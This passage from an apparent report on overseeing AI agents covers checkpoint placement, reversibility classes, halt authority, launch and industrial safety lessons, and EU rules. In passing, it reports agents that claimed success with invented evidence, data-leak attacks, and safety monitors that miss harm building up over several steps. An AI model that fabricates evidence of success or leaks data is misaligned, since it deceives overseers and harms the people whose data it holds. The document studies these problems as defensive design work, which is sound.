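The low figure for human review is surprising, since a person could read the same evidence as the independent judge. The figure depends on what the AI model that labelled the runs assumed each control would inspect. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, so the percentages count the runs where a control had a chance to catch the problem, and it would have caught fewer. None of the 95 runs involved a person, and almost none changed anything outside its own test environment.

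Restoring a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Likewise, an approver at a hold point who refuses a bad merge and tells the agent to retry from the backup also has to correct the matching rule that caused the bad merge.

### Early holds and late holds

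Stopping an error early saves the work an agent would otherwise build on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured this saving with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person worked both with checks during the task and with a single check at the end. A mathematical model placed the checkpoints to minimise total time, including the time to find an error and redo the steps after it.

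Checks during the task cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The model included only time and relied on the assumption that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is correct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need mandatory checkpoints no matter how accurate the agent seems.

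A late hold gives the approver more evidence. Before the merge, the approver can read the plan. Just before the emails go out, the approver can also see the live totals, the errors in each batch and the finished messages. But more evidence doesn't always make an early mistake easier to find. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an AI tool that searches the full record of a failed coding run for the step where it went wrong. The tool located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those in the opening fifth. If an agent goes wrong at the start, everything afterwards is consistent with the mistake, so there is no visible change from good work to bad. When the tool chose the wrong step, it usually picked one too late in the run, by 14.5 steps on average.

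The placement formula helps with this choice. Suppose an early hold on the plan catches 10% of serious errors, and a repair at that stage costs $100. A late hold catches 30%, but a repair costs $20,000 because the agent has already changed live records. These figures are also invented, and *p* is again 1%.

| Loss if nobody catches the error | Value of the early hold | Value of the late hold |
|---|---|---|
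| $500,000 | $500 | $1,440 |
| $25,000 | $25 | $15 |

When the possible loss is far greater than the cost of repair, the hold belongs where the approver is most likely to see the problem. This is usually just before the irreversible step, where launch teams also stop. When the loss is mostly wasted work, an early check is better because repairs cost much less at that point. If a pause costs $50, however, neither hold in the bottom row saves more than it costs, so an automated check or a quick look at the plan would make more sense.

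A company can use both an early and a late hold, but the late hold then has fewer errors left to catch. If the early hold catches 10% of the errors, the value of the late hold falls by at least 10%. It may fall further, because the errors one reviewer misses are often the hardest to see.

Both holds work better when the approver has the original request. Zhao and colleagues had an AI monitor read runs as they unfolded and judge whether each had already failed. It caught 18% of failures when it knew only the task's name and 29% when it also knew the requirements. An agent that has ignored a requirement can look as if it is working normally. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent reported success with invented evidence, usually starting around the point where it could no longer recover. This is another reason to take the evidence at a late hold straight from the database server.

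### Harmless steps that add up

All of this assumes the company knows which steps are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of steps, each with a default rule. The examples here are for the customer database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changes | Act | Searching for duplicates |
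| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | Editing a private script and keeping the old version |
| R2 | A further action at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Renting a test server that has a cancellation fee |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing who may log in to the database |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | Emailing customers |

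An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The live merge might meet all three conditions for a minute, but it no longer does once the warehouse has packed an order under a merged account.

Classifying actions takes judgement. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 software tools that already had a draft class and agreed with the draft on only 75. Most of the other ratings were higher, partly because the draft made different assumptions about who might see a change. Undoing an action can also do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased a colleague's later edits in every test that included such edits. A safer procedure restored the file only if nobody had changed it since.

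Assigning a class to each action still misses harm that builds up over several steps. In Hossain and colleagues' test, for example, sending the auditor a report looked normal, but an earlier step had filled it with raw invoices. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of safety monitors, points out that existing guards typically judge each decision separately, which makes such harm hard to detect.

One remedy is to let earlier steps change the class of later ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on 2,158 recorded runs. Once an agent has read data, the rule classes any action that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have triggered an approval request at the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine requests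 to the simpler rule's 1,895. However, flagging the 11 additional attacks depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and a request stops an attack only if the approver refuses it.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. The paper uses 357 simulated runs by a Claude model to estimate how likely each combination is to end in a violation. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5%. The paper's monitor caught 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms, while an AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%.

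The monitor's result is less impressive than it looks, because almost all the violations came from two kinds of task. Flagging every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set, with 12% false alarms. The labels were also based on which tools the agent used, without checking whether an email contained private data. The monitor's main advantage is that it gave a warning 3.7 steps ahead on average, which would leave time for a hold before the agent sends anything.

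Other papers try to rate the whole sequence of actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calculates a reversibility ratio for a task before the run begins, based on the tools the task uses. A company could use this ratio to decide which tasks need holds, but because it is fixed in advance, it can't reflect what the agent has done so far. *POLAR* (2026) works backwards through a series of tool calls, looking for ways to undo them and adding up what would be lost. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves its highest severity level for runs in which consequential actions get steadily worse, for example when an agent copies data out and then deletes the original.

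For the customer database, a few running totals might be enough. The harness could count the customers the agent has contacted, the orders a restore would erase and the tested backups that remain. It could then hold any action that would leave no tested backup, however the agent tries to carry it out, but allow the agent to delete one of three spare copies without a prompt.

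## Who may call a halt, and whether they do

Hold points and running totals stop an agent only when it meets a kind of problem the company foresaw. For any other problem, someone has to decide to stop the agent, and that person needs both the authority to do so and the willingness to use it. Launch teams put in writing who has this authority. Pilots, drilling crews and nurses often have the authority to stop but continue anyway.

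### How the Shuttle team divided authority

Many people on the Shuttle's launch team could ask for a stop, but only a few could make one happen. NASA's hold and cutoff rules divided the job like this for the last nine minutes of the count:

| Who | What they controlled | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Test director | The countdown clock and all spoken requests for a hold | T-31 seconds |
| Three consoles with a hold switch: the test director's, range safety and cargo, and integration | A stop at the next predefined hold point | T-31 seconds; after that, the switch caused a cutoff |
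| Operator of the Ground Launch Sequencer | The cutoff switch and all spoken requests for a cutoff | Ignition of the solid boosters |
| The sequencer itself | An automatic hold or cutoff when a reading went out of limits | The end of the count |

Every spoken request for a hold went to the test director, so one person always knew why the clock had stopped. The sequencer's operator had less discretion. When someone on the team asked for a cutoff, the operator had to press the switch, and the rules included no step for discussing the request first.

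The test director accepted no spoken holds after T-31 seconds because the count could no longer hold. From then on, the correct request was for a cutoff, made to the sequencer's operator. If someone had called "hold" at T-20 seconds, a colleague would have had to turn the request into a cutoff while the clock ran. The hold switches didn't require anyone to convert the request, although the one for range safety and cargo stopped working at T-10 seconds.

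An agent's "pause" button can fail in the same way once the emails are in the mail queue. The button should then pause the queue, the strongest stop still available, so that a worried person doesn't have to work out which stop still works.

The current US rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 450.157 Communications*, requires launch operators to define, by name or position, who may issue "hold/resume", "go/no go" and abort commands, and to give those people direct access to real-time safety information. Companies that deploy agents could easily overlook the second requirement. A sales manager who has a stop button but can't see the merge won't know when to press it.

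### The range's own "no-go"

At Cape Canaveral, the Eastern Range, which the US Space Force runs, has its own authority to protect people on the ground, so the launch director doesn't have the final say on every danger. The communication problem on Artemis II's launch day fell under the range's authority because it affected the system for destroying a stray rocket. KTVU's *Watch live* reported that someone went to the assembly building to fetch Shuttle-era equipment that could connect to the system. The range dropped its objection once the test had succeeded, so nobody had to overrule it.

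The countdown kept going throughout. IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed* (2026) says that the team halted it, but the same article quotes NASA's commentator, Derrol Nail, as saying "the range is no-go, but that is not stopping us from moving forward". NASA's log also shows the count continuing. The range had withheld consent to the liftoff, which was more than an hour away, so technicians could keep closing the spacecraft's hatches.

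Authority over weather decisions is also split. According to Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs*, the Space Force's weather officers must be "clear and convinced" that the launch breaks none of ten lightning rules before they give a "go". These rules apply to every rocket, and a lightning strike could endanger the public. For some rocket-specific limits, such as high-altitude wind shear, the weather squadron supplies data and the launch provider decides.

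In the customer database example, the team that runs the mail server is in a position like the range's, because it has to protect people who have no say in the merge, including customers and other departments that rely on the server. If the team doubts the mailing list, it can declare the emails "no-go" on Monday morning while the agent keeps testing the merge. The sales manager shouldn't be able to overrule the team, but can answer its objection with a corrected list.

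### Stopping, restarting and waiving

The right to stop a process doesn't have to include the right to restart it or to waive a commit criterion. A company can safely let many people stop a process, because a needless stop usually does little harm. A bad restart or waiver can cause the accident that the stop prevented.

NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a directive renewed in 2025, covers missions for which NASA buys a commercial launch. About five minutes before liftoff, NASA's launch manager polls the parties involved. Every one of them must say "go", so any of them can stop the launch. Once the final part of the countdown starts, nobody, however senior, may waive a mandatory constraint. Anyone who wants an exception has to make the case earlier, when there is still time to examine it.

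Offshore drilling regulators have thought hardest about restarting work after a halt. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) compares how four countries then handled disagreements between workers and managers about whether a job was safe.

| Country | Who decided whether work could resume |
|---|---|
| United States | A person chosen by the company that operated the facility |
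| United Kingdom | The regulator, if it had issued a notice prohibiting the work |
| Norway | The labour inspection authority, after an elected safety representative had halted the work |
| Australia | The regulator, after an inspection |

The board objected to the American arrangement because managers could order a restart to save money before anyone had dealt with the hazard. It also recognised that calling in a regulator is a last resort that a well-run rig should seldom need.

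A company has no inspector to call when an agent has been stopped, but it can give the restart decision to someone other than the person who most wants the job finished. It also needs someone who understands the system, because restarting takes more knowledge than stopping. An employee can stop the merge simply because something looks wrong, but before it restarts, someone must know what caused the problem, which batches the agent completed, whether anybody has since changed those records, and whether the earlier approvals still match what the agent is about to do.

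Restoring the backup also needs separate permission because it erases recent orders, even though it feels like part of stopping. Someone who has just halted the agent in alarm is badly placed to judge whether restoring it is worth losing those orders.

### Pilots who land anyway

An approach to a runway is unstable if, by a set height, the aircraft isn't within limits for measures such as speed and rate of descent. Airline policies then call for a go-around, in which the pilots break off the landing, climb and try again. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around in only about 3% of those.

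Pilots' go-around decisions are the clearest evidence on whether people use a right to stop, because a written threshold defines when they should. Pilots can go around without asking anyone's permission, and they have training and an obvious personal interest in a safe landing.

Nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so pilots who have continued many times may come to think that continuing despite the rule is fine. The foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* points out that go-arounds are also dangerous, and some pilots may be making a reasonable choice between two risks. The same page nevertheless calls failure to go around the number one risk factor in approach and landing accidents.

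A threshold that people ignore 97% of the time might also be too strict. A company's commit criteria can have the same problem. If approvers keep releasing merges that fail a criterion and nothing bad follows, the company should find out whether the approvers have been lucky or the criterion is wrong. It should then enforce the criterion or change it, because approvers who get used to ignoring one criterion may start to ignore the others.

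### The day nobody stopped the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had cemented the well. All three had policies that let workers stop unsafe work. Transocean's also gave each employee an "obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident".

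The official inquiry heard from witnesses who all knew about this authority, but nobody used it that day, even though the crew met numerous anomalies. In its 2011 report, published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, the inquiry counted the failure to stop as a contributing cause of the blowout.

The Deepwater Horizon's crew may not have known they had reason to call a halt. The inquiry found no evidence that they were aware of the multiple anomalies of the last two days. Individual workers may each have seen one odd reading, with nobody putting the readings together. In an earlier safety audit, most of the rig's workers said they understood the hazards of their jobs, but their supervisors were less sure, and one person told the auditors, "They don't know what they don't know." In other cases, fear stops people from speaking up. Before a fatal explosion on another platform in 2012,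 contractors carried on because they thought they would lose their jobs if they stopped work.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Protection from reprisal helps a worker who sees the danger and keeps quiet. It doesn't help one who has seen a single strange number and has no reason to think it matters, or an employee who notices that one customer's address looks odd after a merge. That employee would need to know that two colleagues had noticed the same thing before using a right to stop, so the company should collect such reports in one place.

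After the accident, US rules gave offshore workers both the authority and the responsibility to stop work when danger is imminent. The Chemical Safety Board warned that the responsibility exposes workers to blame whenever they fail to stop work, and may encourage them to avoid noticing problems. British and Norwegian law avoid this. In Britain, safety representatives have powers but no duty to use them, and in Norway a representative who halts work isn't liable for the losses.

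The board also considered "imminent danger" too late a trigger. Drilling crews rely on several barriers at once, so losing one may cause no immediate danger, but the board thought the loss of a critical barrier should still justify a stop. For the customer database, a failed restore test should stop the merge even if every merged record looks perfect, because the company has lost its means of undoing the merge.

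### Nurses at the time-out

In 2010, a survey called *The Silent Treatment* asked more than 6,500 US nurses and nurse managers about warnings from safety tools such as checklists. *What makes clinicians fearful to speak up* reports that 85% had been in a situation where a tool warned them of a problem. Of those, 58%, or about half of everyone surveyed, had also been in situations where they felt unsafe speaking up or couldn't get others to listen. The survey's own report says it used a convenience sample of nurses who answered an emailed invitation, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. The figures also count nurses who had ever been in such a situation, so they don't show what share of warnings went unspoken.

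*Trade-offs between voice and silence* describes a simulation that came closer to measuring that. A senior doctor deliberately created critical situations for anaesthesia teams, some involving fatal doses of drugs. Nurses and trainee doctors challenged the doctor in only a few of these situations. They may have suspected a trick, or trusted that no real patient could die, so the result may not carry over exactly to a real operation.

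People keep quiet for many reasons besides fear of a superior. Gardezi, Lingard and Espin (2009) observed more than 700 procedures for *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* and traced the silences between nurses and surgeons to many different factors. Ignorance of the rules is also only part of the explanation. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* found that hospital staff in Zhongshan, China, scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out only 45% of the time. More training in what the procedure says would probably not close that gap.

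Some findings are more hopeful. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review, cites a study in which about three quarters of trainee and senior doctors recalled a trainee speaking up to prevent harm. In another study it cites, nurses questioned doctors only in certain circumstances, such as when hospital policy supported the nurse's position. The "No Go" in the StartBox system gives staff that kind of support, because a nurse who registers one is following a procedure, which is easier than telling a surgeon to wait.

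### Who can stop an agent

An agent can affect people who never asked for it and may not know it is running. At least five parties could have some right to halt it, and each sees a different part of the run.

The user, here the sales manager, knows what the task was for, so can tell sooner than anyone else that the agent is merging the wrong set of customers. The user should be able to stop that task from anywhere, including a phone, but does not need the ability to stop other people's agents.

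The operator is the team that runs the agent for the company. It can see every agent at once and controls the harness and the credentials, so it should have the power to shut down a whole group of agents. But it may not know whether 900 merges is normal for this task.

The owner of the affected system can refuse without knowing anything about the agent. Railway was in this position at PocketOS. The owner's halt should cover only that system, but the owner shouldn't have to convince the user first.

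Automated monitors avoid much of the trouble that the pilots and nurses had, because they don't worry about their careers or about annoying a surgeon. But a monitor stops the process only for what it measures, and some monitors stop it too often, as one of the AI supervisors did in Canale and Soulis's test. The Shuttle's division of labour suits monitors well. Under it, a monitor may hold the process when a reading crosses a written limit, and a person decides when to continue.

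An agent should always be free to finish its current batch, stop work and explain why. Companies can't rely on agents to do this, because models differ as much as they did in Vaid's experiment on cheating. An agent should never be able to lift a halt, whoever called it. It should be able to stop its own subagents, but no other agents. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in one supplier's email could stop work across much of the company.

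### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee them must be able to spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that left an orders table locked and customer records half merged would arguably not meet this requirement.

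The article comes close to requiring a go/no-go poll for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, such as in policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article specifies who may restart a system after a halt.

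These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Standalone systems include software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. An agent that merges customer records for an office supply company would normally fall outside Article 14.

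The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are older and more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could only cancel everything, and might hesitate to do so for as long as Knight Capital did.

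The regulation also spreads the authority beyond the traders. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. A companion regulation for exchanges, 2017/584, gave the exchange its own kill function, so the owner of the affected system can act when the firm can't, for example by cancelling orders that a member is technically unable to cancel.

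Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still own the shares it had bought by mistake. It would also have to stop the faulty algorithm from sending new orders. The equivalent for the customer database would be a switch that cancels every queued email and shows which agent queued it. This would help only the customers whose emails haven't gone out.

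### Everyone or one person

A company could let every employee halt an agent or give the right to one designated person. Suppose one person watching has a 10% chance of stopping a bad merge and a 1% chance of stopping a sound one by mistake. The table shows the chances for five people who judge independently. All the starting figures are invented.

| Who may stop the merge | Chance that someone stops a bad merge | Chance that someone stops a sound merge |
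|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1% |
| Five people, each as alert as the one | 41% | 4.9% |
| Five people, each one fifth as alert because the others are watching | 9.6% | 1% |

If the five watchers stay alert, they catch four times as many bad merges as one would, but if each relies on the others, the company does no better than with one. Their judgements may also not be independent, since five people who read the same misleading summary will probably all miss the same error.

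A Norwegian hospital shows how responsibility can be diluted in this way. *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses* (Haugen, Murugesh and colleagues, 2013) reports answers from 275 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses, 63% of whom agreed that checking the patient, the site and the procedure should be a joint responsibility. But only the nurse anaesthetists routinely checked patients' identities before surgery, and the rest of the team seemed to rely on them. Of the respondents, 19% had seen the wrong patient brought into an operating room. The hospital ran the survey in 2009, before it introduced time-outs, so the answers describe a team that shared these checks without anyone being assigned to do them.

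The cost of false halts depends on the kind of stop. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 merges, ten of them bad, five alert people would stop about three more bad merges and 39 more sound ones than a single watcher would. If each needless halt is a $50 pause, the extra false alarms cost about $1,900, which is cheap for preventing about three disasters. If each is an emergency stop that leaves half-merged records costing $2,000 to repair, they cost about $77,000. A disgruntled employee, or an outsider who can fake a stop message, could also do much more damage with an emergency stop than with a pause.

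The best arrangement therefore combines the two. Everyone can call a hold, which lets the agent finish its batch and wait. A few trained people can stop the agent at once. One named person is assigned to watch each run, with everyone else as backup. The Shuttle team worked in much the same way. Many people could speak up, three consoles had hold switches, and one operator sat at the cutoff switch.

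In the sample below, the company assigns authority by position and names a deputy for each, because someone must be awake when a merge runs overnight. The sales manager watches the run during the day, and the duty engineer watches it at night. If neither the holder nor the deputy answers, the agent stays stopped.

| Position | Call a hold | Stop the agent at once | Restart | Waive a commit criterion |
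|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee, including customer service staff who read replies to the first 20 emails | Yes | No; calls the duty engineer | No | No |
| Sales manager (user) | Yes | Yes, for this task | Only before the live merge begins, and only after the manager's own hold | No |
| Duty engineer (operator) | Yes | Yes, for any or all agents | Only with the database administrator's agreement | No |
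| Database administrator (owner of the records) | Yes | Yes, by cutting off access to the database | Yes, and decides whether to restore the backup | No |
| Mail server team (owner of the mail system) | Yes, for emails | Yes, by pausing the mail queue | Yes, for emails it has stopped | No |
| Automated monitor | Yes, at written limits | Yes, if the last tested backup is at risk | No | No |
| The agent | Yes, for its own work | Yes, for itself and its subagents | No | No |
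| Head of operations | Yes | No; calls the duty engineer | No | Yes, in writing, before the live merge begins |

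## Keeping a deadline from overriding a halt

A person can have the authority to stop an agent and still let it run because a customer expects the result by Friday. Official inquiries into spaceflight failures seldom found that managers had overruled a halt. More often, they found that people under pressure had withdrawn their own objections or had already stopped treating a fault as a reason to halt.

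### Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from one of the solid boosters through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, had recommended against launching. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs how that recommendation changed.

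The team had called off a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds, and the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. Early that evening, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. On a longer call that began at 8:45 p.m., its engineers advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. On that flight, a year earlier, more soot had blown past the seals than on any other.

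Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected. One said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, later said he objected because Thiokol was proposing a new commit criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones, and a 53-degree limit might rule out launching until April. There was also a technical argument that cold couldn't be the whole explanation, because soot had passed a seal on a flight at 75°F too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify the danger when asked.

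Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

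The manager who was appalled had also said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the halt would probably have held if Thiokol had stood by it. Lund testified that his company normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail the next day, so any proof that they all would fail would have been wrong. The evidence was inconclusive, which would normally have stopped the launch but that night allowed it to go ahead.

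The launch director and the two most senior Shuttle managers never heard about the argument. Mulloy testified that the launch broke no commit criterion and needed no waiver, so he treated the dispute as one for his own level to resolve. Without a criterion for joint temperature, he had one less reason to stop the launch or to tell anyone above him. The crew that inspected the launch pad for ice that morning measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster but didn't report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature either. The launch director later told the commission that if his team had had Thiokol's information, it would not have launched below 53°F.

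The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. It traced the schedule pressure back several years, to an early plan to fly one mission a week. NASA had cut that target repeatedly, but even the nine missions of 1985 strained its resources.

The first defence against a deadline is to write the criteria early, while nobody is waiting to launch. NASA's later weather rules for the Shuttle set a minimum air temperature for launch that depends on wind and humidity. The lowest limits are about 36°F, so a morning at 26°F would have broken the rule. NASA made the separate limits for fuelling stricter than any part of the vehicle needs, so that no engineering team would have to analyse the effects of cold just before the tanks were filled. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, were still making charts as they sent them to NASA. The rules also include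 a formula for when the vehicle has warmed up enough after a cold spell.

### The lightning rules

A rocket climbing through electrified cloud can trigger lightning that would not have happened otherwise. Apollo 12 did this in 1969 but recovered and completed its mission. In 1987, the uncrewed rocket Atlas-Centaur 67 also triggered lightning and was lost. In its current lightning standard, NASA (2023) reports that no other US launch vehicle has triggered or met lightning since that loss and the strict enforcement of lightning criteria that followed. This record doesn't show how many safe launches the rules delayed.

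The Shuttle's version opens by stating that its weather constraints "shall not be waived". This protects the forecaster as well as the rocket, because pressing the forecaster to support an exception is pointless if nobody can grant one.

A rule without waivers can still be flexible. The Shuttle could not launch for 30 minutes after lightning within ten nautical miles of its flight path. An exception, written in advance with no launch at stake, allowed an earlier launch if the cloud that produced the lightning was more than ten miles away and instruments near the strike had shown a weak electric field for 15 minutes. A team in a hurry could therefore shorten the wait by taking measurements, but could not argue for a waiver.

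NASA's current standard also closes two loopholes. When it is unclear which of several criteria applies to a cloud, the launch operator must apply all of them. The operator also may not switch off an instrument "to create the appearance of meeting a requirement". Meeting every criterion doesn't oblige anyone to launch. Under the Shuttle rules, the launch director could hold at any time because of unstable weather.

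### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the whole programme had been under pressure to meet a deadline more than a year away.

NASA's space station was late and over budget, and the agency needed to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. In 2001, NASA planned to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers approved it, and they assumed they could move it. But the date stayed fixed as other flights slipped, and NASA ended up needing ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. Each month, the Shuttle and station managers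 briefed NASA's administrator, and typically more than half of their slides were about the margin left in the schedule. To regain time, the managers cut back structural inspections and some testing.

Meanwhile, foam kept coming off the tank. In October 2002, a large piece dented a booster on another Shuttle. NASA had formally recorded earlier losses of this kind as anomalies, but this time managers only assigned an "action" to find the cause. They set the due date after the next launch, then moved it past Columbia's launch too, so Columbia flew with the question still open. NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same place, but the board later found that foam had come off there on about 10% of all missions.

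Managers had come to describe foam loss as "in family", or normal by the standard of earlier flights. Comparison with earlier flights works well for noticing new faults but badly for old ones, because each flight that survives a fault makes it look more normal. If an agent has wrongly combined a few customers every month for a year, this month's errors will look ordinary next to earlier merges, so the company should also compare each merge with a written limit.

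The chairman of the Columbia accident board said that every manager denied schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board concluded that the evidence supported the workers. People who set a deadline are evidently poor judges of whether it is distorting decisions.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The project responsible for the boosters that destroyed Challenger had no such separation. In July 1985, after a seal failed on one flight, Mulloy, whose project had to deliver boosters on time, placed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Today, a NASA project that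 wants to adapt the lightning rules needs formal approval from the agency's Technical Authority.

### Starliner

In mid-2024, NASA sent two astronauts to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station. The capsule returned empty, and the astronauts, who had expected to be away for eight days, came home months later on another company's spacecraft.

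NASA published its investigation in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* lists the three root causes it identified: NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture at NASA that accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to fly crews. Schedule pressure appears as a contributing factor rather than a root cause. SpaceQ quotes the investigation's finding that "persistent proximity to launch over several years created a high-stress environment" and limited risk-reduction work. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told reporters that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026).

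For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme's scheduled launch was no more than six months away. This helps explain how a project can run years late and still never have time for a thorough test. A nine-month test doesn't fit when the launch keeps being rescheduled to within six months, but one long delay announced at the start would have left room for it.

The burden of proof seems to have shifted again. Some of the people interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This time, the halt stayed in place and the capsule returned without a crew. Another thruster failed during the descent, and according to the investigation, losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew.

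Isaacman has since said that NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until it understands the technical causes and has fully qualified the propulsion system. The next crewed flight now depends on a condition instead of a date, which makes "no-go" the default. Somebody still has to decide when the condition is met, so the pressure remains, but an inconclusive test now counts against flying.

### The Artemis II rollback

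NASA's Moon rocket completed a successful countdown rehearsal on 19 February 2026. The next day, the agency said Artemis II was on track to launch as early as 6 March. Scientific American reported that NASA revealed a new fault a day later. Helium, which pressurises the fuel tanks and purges the engines, wasn't flowing properly to the rocket's upper stage.

The Artemis 2 mission was already a month late, and it could launch on only a handful of days each month (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Isaacman immediately gave up the March dates. In a post quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA’s Artemis 2 rocket hit by new problem*, he wrote that engineers could fix the problem only inside the assembly building, whatever its cause.

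The rocket left the pad on 25 February. Engineers redesigned a connector on the helium line, where a seal had restricted the flow. They also used the time to recharge batteries and replace seals on the liquid oxygen line, according to Astronomy's *Artemis 2 on track for April 1 launch* (2026). NASA (2026) then found that some wiring for the flight termination system needed replacing, which moved the return to the pad from 19 to 20 March. The schedule had room for a one-day delay, and the rocket launched on 1 April.

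This halt was easier to call than Challenger's would have been. Nobody disputed the fault, and it couldn't be repaired on the pad. Rolling back quickly was both the cautious choice and the best way to keep the April dates. Managers who face a doubtful warning the night before a launch don't have these advantages, but a company can recreate part of them by choosing the next date before the first attempt begins. The delay is then a known number of days, and the person who calls the halt doesn't have to defend an open-ended one.

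### How users loosen their own gates

The pressure on people who use agents to override a halt comes mostly from impatience and from the output they lose while the agent waits. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. But a manager who reads that figure will probably start to see every approval prompt as lost output.

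Anthropic's data from June 2026 show how Claude Code users respond to the prompts.

| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect | Another 43% |
| Switched off the prompts at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
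| Started with the prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

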